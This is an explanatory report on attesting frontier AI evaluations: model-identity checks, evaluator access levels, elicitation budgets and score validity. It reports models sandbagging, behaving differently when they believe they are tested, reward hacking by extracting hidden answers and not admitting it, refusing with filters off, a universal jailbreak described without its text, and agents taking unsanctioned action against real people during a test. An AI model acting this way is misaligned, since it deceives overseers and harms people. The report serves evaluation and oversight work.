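Any reader can check the hash of an open-weight model, but only the developer and people it gives access to the weights can check a closed model's. An evaluator who worked through an API has to take the developer's word for the hash, and a dishonest developer could compute it from some other file. It would be better for the evaluator to compute the hash on the machine that served the model during the tests.

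A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that either file produced the test answers or is producing the answers customers get now. Rounding the weights to a lower precision or storing the same numbers in a different order changes the hash, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the model has changed in any way that matters.

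### Sealing the record with a commitment

A developer may not want to publish even a hash. A changed hash would show rivals when the company had updated a model, and matching hashes would reveal that two products had the same weights. A hash also doesn't hide a short record, because a reader can hash every possible record and see which one matches. If the record consists of one of four reasoning settings and the on-or-off state of five safeguards, there are only 4 × 2⁵ = 128 possibilities, which a reader could check in a moment.

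A salted commitment deals with both problems. The evaluator chooses a long random number *r*, the salt, joins it to the record *m*, and publishes

C = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Nobody can test guesses about *m* without knowing *r*. The evaluator can later open the commitment by giving *r* and *m* to a regulator, a court or the public, who recompute C and check that it matches. It can't swap in a different record, because finding another one that gives the same C is infeasible. With a separate salt for each field, the evaluator could open the list of safeguards and keep the system prompt sealed.

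This proves that the record existed when the evaluator published C and that nobody has altered it since. The record could still have been false from the start, so readers have to trust whoever wrote it. They also depend on someone being willing to open the commitment. The attestation should state who holds the salt and who can demand it. It should also contain the only commitment for that test, since a dishonest party could publish several and later open whichever was convenient.

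### Signing

A digital signature identifies who signed a file. The signer applies a private key to the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A developer can sign its model's weights this way, as software companies sign their programs. An evaluator can sign an attestation that includes the hash of the weights, so that nobody can alter the text or attach it to another model without detection.

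Providers could also sign individual answers. *Verifiable AI inference* (2026), a blog post, explains that the signature shows that a trusted authority vouches for an output, but not that the model ran correctly. Readers still have to trust the signer's honesty and assume that nobody has stolen the key.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run code in a protected area and sign a certificate identifying the code that is running. (Engineers also call this certificate an attestation, in a different sense of the word.) *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a check in which the provider publishes its source code and the fingerprints of the finished program, and a customer or auditor compares the certificate with those fingerprints. Public logs preserve the certificates so that an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

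The certificate can also show that the expected model has loaded, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting hosted by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Unlike a hash, this connects the weights to a running system. It can also cover the system prompt and the filters if they are inside the protected area, but it would not cover a filter on a separate gateway.

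Readers have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, including how they protect their keys. They must also trust whoever has physical access to it, since these systems offer little protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Current versions are mostly unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Protected hardware doesn't guarantee that a provider is sound in other ways. Miller recounts how the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs only on protected hardware. The problem was leaked data, so the episode doesn't show that any certificate misidentified a model.

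### Proofs of inference

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) describes FlashProve, a system that does not depend on a trusted chip. It uses a zkSNARK, a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the model's secret weights.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a method with two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. For each request, the provider then produces a proof that the committed weights generated the output tokens.

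Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. According to Pogorelec, one Nvidia H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second, and proving takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

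That takes a lot of computation, but progress has been fast. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models.

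FlashProve is fast enough that an evaluator could prove every answer in a small question-and-answer test. Forty questions asked 100 times each make 4,000 requests. At 1,024 tokens per request, one H100 would need a little over ten hours to prove them all, the proofs would take up 75 gigabytes, and checking them would take about 19 hours. However, FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out long reasoning and most agent tasks. OpenAI mentions a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens. Even without the limit, one H100 would take ten and a half days to prove that many.

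For an attestation, the test transcripts and the public product's replies could both carry proofs against the same commitment, so anyone could confirm that the same weights produced both while the weights stayed secret. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator to have scored the transcripts properly, and to trust the checking software. The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the system's main security properties in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code are separate, and that the team does not promise they match.

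Readers willing to rely on an intermediary can use checks that take less computation. A trusted party with access to the weights can rerun the model on the same inputs and compare the outputs, although small differences in the order of arithmetic can change an answer. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead compares compact hashes of the model's internal activity, which can reveal a change in the model, prompt or numerical precision. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) checks only samples of the computation, which is faster but gives less certainty.

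Sampling works well for transcripts too. If 5 per cent of them came from a different model, a checker who reran 60 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of these. The developer must hand over or commit to all the transcripts before it learns which ones the checker will pick.

### A matching hash and a misleading score

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator gives Model M the same forty pathogen questions through the public API while a biology classifier is on. The classifier blocks 30 questions, and the model answers 6 of the other 10 correctly. The attestation reads, "Model M, weights hash 7c1e…, answered 6 of 40 questions correctly, well below our threshold of 20." A month later, the developer gives a research partner the same weights without the classifier. The partner hashes its copy, gets the same hash, and concludes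 that the attestation applies. On the partner's machines, the model answers 30 of the 40 questions correctly.

Nobody lied, and the hash was correct, but it identified only the weights, while the score came from the weights and the classifier together. Adding the entries "biology classifier on" and "30 of 40 questions blocked" would have prevented the mistake. The partner would then have seen that the model got 6 right out of the 10 questions that reached it. If the API had passed the blocked questions to a weaker model that got 8 of them right, the attestation would have reported the two models' combined score of 14 out of 40.

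Hidden safeguards like the one Anthropic planned for Fable 5 could cause the same problem. A modified prompt or a steering vector leaves the main weights file unchanged, as does fine-tuning if the developer stores the extra weights separately, so the file's hash would still match. A proof of inference should expose the steering vector and the extra weights, because they change the computation that the provider committed to. It would not expose a modified prompt unless it also fixed the model's full input text. An evaluator who relies on such a proof should state whether it covered the system prompt, and publish either the prompt or a commitment to it.

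## What must be said about the evaluator's access?

An evaluator that knows exactly which model it is testing can still miss a dangerous capability if it can only send the model questions. An attestation must therefore describe what the evaluator could do with the model, what it could read about the model, and whom it could ask. Readers need this mainly to judge the risk of a false negative, meaning a dangerous capability that the test missed.

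The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argues that an evaluator testing a product should get somewhat deeper access than the product's users will, because if the evaluator still can't draw out a capability, that is better evidence that users won't either. A claim about stolen or published weights requires deep access, since anyone who has the weights can do whatever they like with them.

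### What each kind of access can reveal

An evaluator who can only query a model can find the abilities it displays when asked, but can easily miss rare successes. If Model M gives a correct and dangerous answer once in 100 attempts on average, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. Queries are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

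Evaluators can avoid false negatives from refusals by testing a helpful-only model, and those from filters if they are allowed to switch off the classifiers. Neither kind of access helps much if the model is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can expose some sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). If a model writes "I should get this one wrong", its wrong answer does not show that it lacked the knowledge. METR acknowledged that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

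An evaluator who can edit a model's reasoning traces learns more than one who can only read them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, an evaluator specialising in deception by AI systems, ran with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is good evidence that a model's belief about being tested can change what an evaluator sees. It gives no estimate of sandbagging on a weapons test, because the experiment measured how the model behaved and not what it knew.

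Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that the model has but does not produce in response to any prompt the evaluator tries. An evaluator who fine-tunes the model and repeats the test imitates an attacker who has the weights, or a customer who can fine-tune the model through its provider. The evaluator has to keep the answers out of the training examples, or the test may measure what the fine-tuning taught the model.

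Log-probabilities show the likelihood the model assigns to each possible next token, so an evaluator who can see them depends less on luck in sampling. If the dangerous answer is a single word with a 1 per cent probability, the evaluator can read that probability directly instead of sampling until the word appears.

Activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, can reveal that the model recognises a test even when its reasoning trace never mentions it. Apollo reports that Anthropic looked inside its Mythos Preview model and found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for stated awareness. An evaluator who had only the traces would have missed most of this. An evaluator who is also allowed to alter activations can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. These methods can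 be wrong, so finding no problem does not prove that the model was trying its best.

Internal documents help the evaluator find gaps in its own testing. If the developer's report shows that its staff got the same model to answer 25 of the 40 pathogen questions correctly, an evaluator who got 6 correct answers knows that its elicitation was poor. A list of the biology topics in the training data can also suggest tests that the evaluator hadn't thought of.

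Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a worrying result that a team dismissed as a fluke. They also matter for dangers that don't come from the model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final checkpoint cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, or how staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

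More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for the lack of another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that an evaluator who can only query the model would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor, even with the full training dataset.

### Three levels of access

That paper separates access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. It calls querying the model "black-box" access, partial access to its internals "grey-box", and full access to them "white-box". It then combines the dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

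| Dimension | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, reasoning traces, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct testing of classifiers |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, the developer's assertions about its own tests, how safeguards work and perform | Settings used to run the model, connections to tools and data, methods behind the developer's tests | Detailed make-up of the training data, design of the harness, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
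| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is meant for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. (Gradients show how a small change inside the model would alter its output.)

When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators got inconsistent access to models, limited information that they often could not verify, and days instead of weeks to do their work. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is too short for AL1 regardless of their other access. No outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. The paper also describes reporting of access as inconsistent, and notes that its levels had to be based on those public reports, so they may not match what companies really provided. Some companies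 have since let evaluators into their offices, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's agreements fall short of the employee-level access it had pledged.

An attestation can use a label such as "AL2" as shorthand, but it must also list the access the evaluator had, because sources already define the labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but puts raw reasoning traces and system prompts in AL2, where the original has both in AL1. A single label also can't describe uneven access. For example, no level fits an evaluator who had fine-tuning rights, hardly any documents and five working days.

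### Why a level of assurance is something else

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These levels describe how much confidence an evaluator's conclusion deserves, rather than how much access the evaluator had.

At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. Auditors take less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither of these two levels is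 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Deep access is necessary for high assurance but not sufficient. Suppose an evaluator spends six weeks with the weights, activations and training records of Model M, but takes the developer's word that Model M is the one the developer's staff and customers use. The evaluator's conclusion about the company's products then depends on an unchecked statement. The abbreviations for the access and assurance scales are also nearly identical, so a hurried reader could mistake "AL3 access" for AAL-3 assurance. An attestation that uses either scale should spell out its name and cite its definition.

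### What European rules require

The European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations, gradients, reasoning traces, and the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations as examples of that access. Information can include the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. Apollo Research, however, says much the same list applies to a developer's in-house evaluators, and suggests official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access.

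The code also requires access to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access* matches these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but acknowledges that the code can be read in other ways. Readers therefore learn very little about the evaluator's access from an attestation that reports "adequate access under the EU code".

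The European Commission has stronger powers for its own evaluations. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to Uuk, a draft regulation of 12 March 2026 specifies that this covers model weights, the infrastructure that hosts them, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission could also make a provider turn off logging that would track the evaluation.

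Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, welcomes these powers but finds gaps. The draft sets no duration for an evaluation, doesn't make clear that the Commission can test a model before its safety mitigations are added, and doesn't provide for publishing the outcome. A private evaluator invited by a company can't invoke any of these powers, so they don't make its attestation more credible.

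### The security case for limiting access

Developers have real reasons to hold back. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, drew on 39 experts to identify seven security risks:

- theft of the model;
- theft of enough know-how to rebuild it;
- tampering with it;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that stays open after the work has ended.

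Their example of accidental exposure is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Lighter access also carries risks. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

The LLaMA case is a strong argument against handing out copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting an evaluator fine-tune a model or read its activations on the developer's own servers, which the weights never leave. Temporary accounts, audit trails and on-site reading rooms reduce the remaining risks, though they take up staff time. AVERI, an auditing institute, ran a pilot audit with Google DeepMind through an enclave, a protected computing environment. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and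 Governance* (2026) quotes a description of this as a middle ground "between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". Hurel and colleagues themselves oppose blanket restriction and favour matching the protections to each evaluation.

There is little reason to keep the evaluator's access secret, because describing it, like disclosing other facts about the evaluator's own work, gives an attacker almost no help. Naming someone who currently holds credentials might make that person a target, but the evaluator can avoid this by publishing after the accounts are closed.

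Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need privacy, to protect the test questions they hold back. The EU code forbids signatories to store or analyse test runs by external evaluators without the evaluators' express permission. Because of the risk of contamination, an attestation should disclose whether the developer could see the questions.

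### Requested, granted, refused and used

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, is about how to ensure useful results now that key AI companies have committed to letting outsiders examine their operations. Its title states its central point. Access only gives an evaluator the opportunity to collect evidence. An evaluator with permission to read activations may lack the tools to interpret them. One with ten thousand internal documents may have time to read two hundred, and if the developer chose those two hundred, they may show very little.

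An attestation should therefore report separately what access the evaluator requested, what the developer granted or refused, and what the evaluator used. The entries below are invented.

| Kind of access | Requested | Granted or refused | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Granted | 40 questions, 100 attempts each |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Summaries only; developer cited trade secrets | 300 of 4,000 read |
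| Fine-tuning | Yes | Refused; developer cited staff time | None |
| Activations | No; evaluator had no tools for them | Not applicable | None |
| Internal test reports | All five | Two granted, chosen by the developer | Both read in full |
| Staff interviews | Four people | Three granted, with a manager present | Three hours |
| Tests kept out of developer's logs | Yes | Refused | Not applicable |

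Each gap in access should narrow the conclusion. This evaluator could report that it prompted the helpful-only model and did not find the capability. Without fine-tuning the model, it shouldn't claim anything about what a thief could get from the weights. The entry on activations matters because the evaluator never asked for access to them, so the developer did nothing wrong in that case.

Readers also need something to compare the evaluator's access with. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the comparison is useful. If the developer's own staff had fine-tuned the model for their biology tests, the developer's refusal to let the outsider do the same would look worse, and the outsider's negative result would count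 for less.

Evaluators will be most tempted to leave out the requests that the company refused. Companies mostly give access voluntarily, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes the warning that "you have to stay on their good side". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluation, for not addressing how the hope of future access influences present findings. An evaluator might soften its list of refusals or avoid requests it expects the company to resent.

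*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls on embedded evaluators to be transparent about the nature of their access, and on companies to help them do so. A standard table would make that easier. If every attestation had the same rows, an evaluator could record a refusal of access without seeming to single out the developer, and readers would notice a missing row.

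## How should elicitation effort be reported?

Even an evaluator with every kind of access can underestimate a model by making little use of that access. Suppose Model M answers 6 of the 40 pathogen questions correctly when the evaluator asks each one once, and 19 after a specialist has spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools. Both scores are accurate, but each depends on both the model and the work done to draw out its abilities. An attestation should therefore report the elicitation budget, meaning the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), attempts, money, staff and days that the evaluator used.

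### How much extra effort can change a score

The clearest evidence comes from hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. According to OpenAI, when AISI raised the budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still improving at the highest budget. A percentage like this is hard to interpret without the two scores, since a rise from 10 completed steps to 16 and a rise from 1 to 1.6 are both 60 per cent.

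One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model tested completed this range on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens could truthfully have attested that no model completed it.

Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found the same effect on shorter hacking tasks (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, 2026). Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average.

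AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the strongest models of mid-2026, the estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, so a small budget runs out on the longest tasks first.

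Extra tokens help less in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
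| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. Scores on the two software tests rose little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on these two tests by about 25 per cent.

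On HealthBench, by contrast, models gained almost nothing from a larger token budget, even though the usual budget was tiny. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model answering questions about pathogens usually can't check its answers that way. A large token count is therefore weaker evidence of effort in a biology test than in a hacking test, and expert prompting or fine-tuning probably matters more.

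The harness affects how well a model can use its tokens. Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier steps with a summary. GPT-5.5 performed better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, and OpenAI concluded that testing without it would underestimate what some models can do.

Feedback also affects scores. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers after a wrong one, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 25.2 points if the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points if they were not. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because someone attacking a server can often see at once whether an exploit worked. It is less realistic in a test of instructions for growing a virus, because someone following them would not find out so quickly whether they worked.

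### What to record

This invented record covers a second, more thorough test of Model M.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harness and tools | Evaluator's harness, version 2.1, with compaction; web search and code execution |
| Prompting | 14 prompt designs tried on 10 practice questions; the best one used on the other 30 |
| Fine-tuning | 600 biology questions with answers, none from the test |
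| Tokens | Limit of 5 million per attempt; average 1.1 million |
| Attempts | 50 per question, with no feedback between them |
| Scoring rule | Question counts as solved if any attempt is correct |
| Cost | $7,500 for 1,500 attempts, at April 2026 prices |
| Calendar time | 14 to 29 April 2026, 12 working days |
| Staff | Two virologists, 60 hours in total; one engineer, 80 hours |
| Score at half the token limit | 9 of 30 |
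| Score at the full limit | 11 of 30 |

An evaluator needs separate practice questions because adjusting prompts on the same questions it later reports will inflate the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. With forty questions, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final test, too few for a precise score. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a small test may need a different split. The record should also include the discarded prompts, because a reader who sees that 14 designs gave similar scores can be more confident that a fifteenth would not have changed the result much.

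The number of attempts can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model solved 66.7 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks when scored on a single attempt and 90.5 per cent when allowed five. Results from a small number of attempts also depend heavily on chance. The card reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while AISI later reported 3 of 10. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would succeed at most once in ten attempts 38 per cent of the time, and at least three times 32 per cent of the time, so the two results may differ only by chance.

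Staff hours and calendar days help show how much work people put into an evaluation. Token counts are not enough, because an evaluator could use a billion tokens over a weekend without anyone reading what the model wrote. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its standard evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, six for each task, which should take about a day in theory. The whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks, because staff have to choose a harness, repair broken tasks and look for cheating.

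Staff expertise matters most when eliciting a model's capabilities requires subject knowledge. A virologist would notice that an answer about viral culture is nearly right and needs one follow-up question, but an engineer might not. The attestation does not need to name the staff, since a description such as "two virologists" is enough.

### Whether the score was still rising

If a model's score was still rising when the money ran out, the evaluator has found only a lower bound on its ability. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the full token limit with the score at half the limit:

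g = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a value of g below 1 as weak remaining growth. Model M went from 9 of 30 to 11 of 30, or from 30 to 36.7 per cent, so g is 6.7/0.301, or about 22. That is well above 1, although it depends on just two questions. By this measure, all ten models that AISI tested on its short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

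A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can have several causes. On The Last Ones, the curves for both the oldest and the newest model tested levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think the older one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Limits on time or turns can also flatten a curve artificially, and a different harness might make it rise again.

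Publishing the whole curve of performance against effort is better than publishing one score, and it reveals none of the questions. OpenAI did something similar in its preview card for GPT-5.6, which shows performance at different levels of reasoning effort. If an attestation has room for only a sentence, the GPT-5.5 card provides a good example. It gives AISI's limits of 50 million tokens for short tasks and 100 million for cyber ranges, and reports that performance "continued to scale up to those limits".

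Keeping the token budget the same from year to year makes models easier to compare, but it may hide more of the newer models' ability, because they generally gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the year to mid-2026, AISI's estimate of the rate of progress in hacking was about 60 per cent higher with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

### Two per cent, or $250

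Suppose that a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2 per cent of attempts, that each attempt costs $5, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. The average cost of a success is $5/0.02 = $250.

An attestation should give both the success rate and the cost per success whenever an attacker could keep trying. The same results can be reported as "2 per cent" or "$250 per success", and readers may draw different conclusions from each. Someone who sees only the success rate will probably conclude that the model nearly always fails and would be little use to a criminal, while the cost will lead them to conclude that almost any criminal could afford it.

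Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It did so when it tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26 per cent on a set of long hacking challenges, up from 9 per cent for GPT-5.4, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7.

The $250 figure can also mislead because it assumes that the attacker can recognise a success at no extra cost. That is often reasonable in hacking, but if the model were proposing recipes and each one cost $1,000 to test in a laboratory, a success would cost $1,005/0.02 = $50,250 on average. An attestation should state whether its figure includes the cost of checking each attempt.

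The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A 2 per cent average over fifty tasks could mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 49, in which case further attempts would not solve any more tasks. Real results are often partly like this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. The evaluator should therefore publish how many tasks the model solved always, sometimes and never.

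Cost per success also depends on the token limit. If the limit is very low, successes are rare and therefore expensive. If it is very high, the evaluator pays for long runs that continue after the model has made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several limits to find where it is lowest.

### Checking that the score is valid

A score can be wrong in either direction even when the evaluator has worked hard. Reward hacking and contamination raise it, refusals and sandbagging lower it, and broken tasks can do either. If an attestation is meant to reassure readers about a model, they most need to know about the errors that lower the score.

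Reward hacking has become common enough to change headline results, as when METR roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time, and got very different estimates depending on how it treated the cheating:

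| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these results as a robust measurement. An attestation that gave only the first result would have hidden how much it depended on the scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. In a hacking test, breaking into the scoring system may even be evidence of the skill the test is meant to measure. An evaluator should state how it scores cheating, how many runs were affected, and, if the difference is large, the score under each treatment.

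The attestation should also explain how the evaluator looked for cheating. AISI found that every model it checked had attempted to cheat in its hacking evaluations, at rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their reasoning traces often showed no sign of it, so an evaluator who only asked the model or skimmed its reasoning could easily have missed it. METR searches its transcripts with language models, keywords and human readers, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

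A model can still refuse tasks after the developer turns off its filters. SecureBio tested two early GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological filters disabled. According to the OpenAI card, the model still refused often enough on one set of tasks to limit SecureBio's analysis. SecureBio reported a "refusal-corrected" result, adjusted for the refusals. An attestation that uses such a correction should also give the uncorrected score and the number of refusals.

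To detect contamination, OpenAI recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. The International Network advises evaluators to turn off internet access where it isn't essential, but AISI deliberately enabled it in a cyber evaluation because a capable attacker would have it. Either choice can be right, provided the attestation states whether the model had internet access.

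Broken tasks include questions with a wrong answer key and exercises with missing files. If the evaluator discovers that 4 of the 40 pathogen questions had wrong keys, it should report a score out of 36 and say that it removed four. The model may also be running badly, for instance because a provider has set it up incorrectly. The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

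### When the method is hazardous

The main hazards in an effort record are jailbreaks and fine-tuning data.

An evaluator can report how much work a jailbreak took and what it achieved without publishing the jailbreak itself. The GPT-5.5 card reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, after six hours of expert work. In its later playbook, OpenAI added that AISI had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a harness that reapplied the jailbreak at each turn. This explains why the attack worked in long sessions but doesn't reveal the jailbreak itself.

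Even from the six-hour figure, attackers learn that a universal jailbreak exists and is fairly quick to find. Waiting to publish it until the developer has strengthened its safeguards reduces this risk, but the attestation must then state whether anyone retested them. OpenAI updated its safeguards and disclosed in the card that AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the copy it received.

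An evaluator that withholds a method entirely should at least publish the scores with and without it. For example, reporting that "an undisclosed prompting method raised the score from 6 to 14" would show readers that the method mattered a lot, without helping anyone copy it.

Strong elicitation can also be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the developers' hacking filters. It later disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. An evaluator may reasonably run a weaker test after an incident like this, but it should then state which methods it avoided for safety reasons, because an attacker would have no reason to avoid them.

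### The determined attacker

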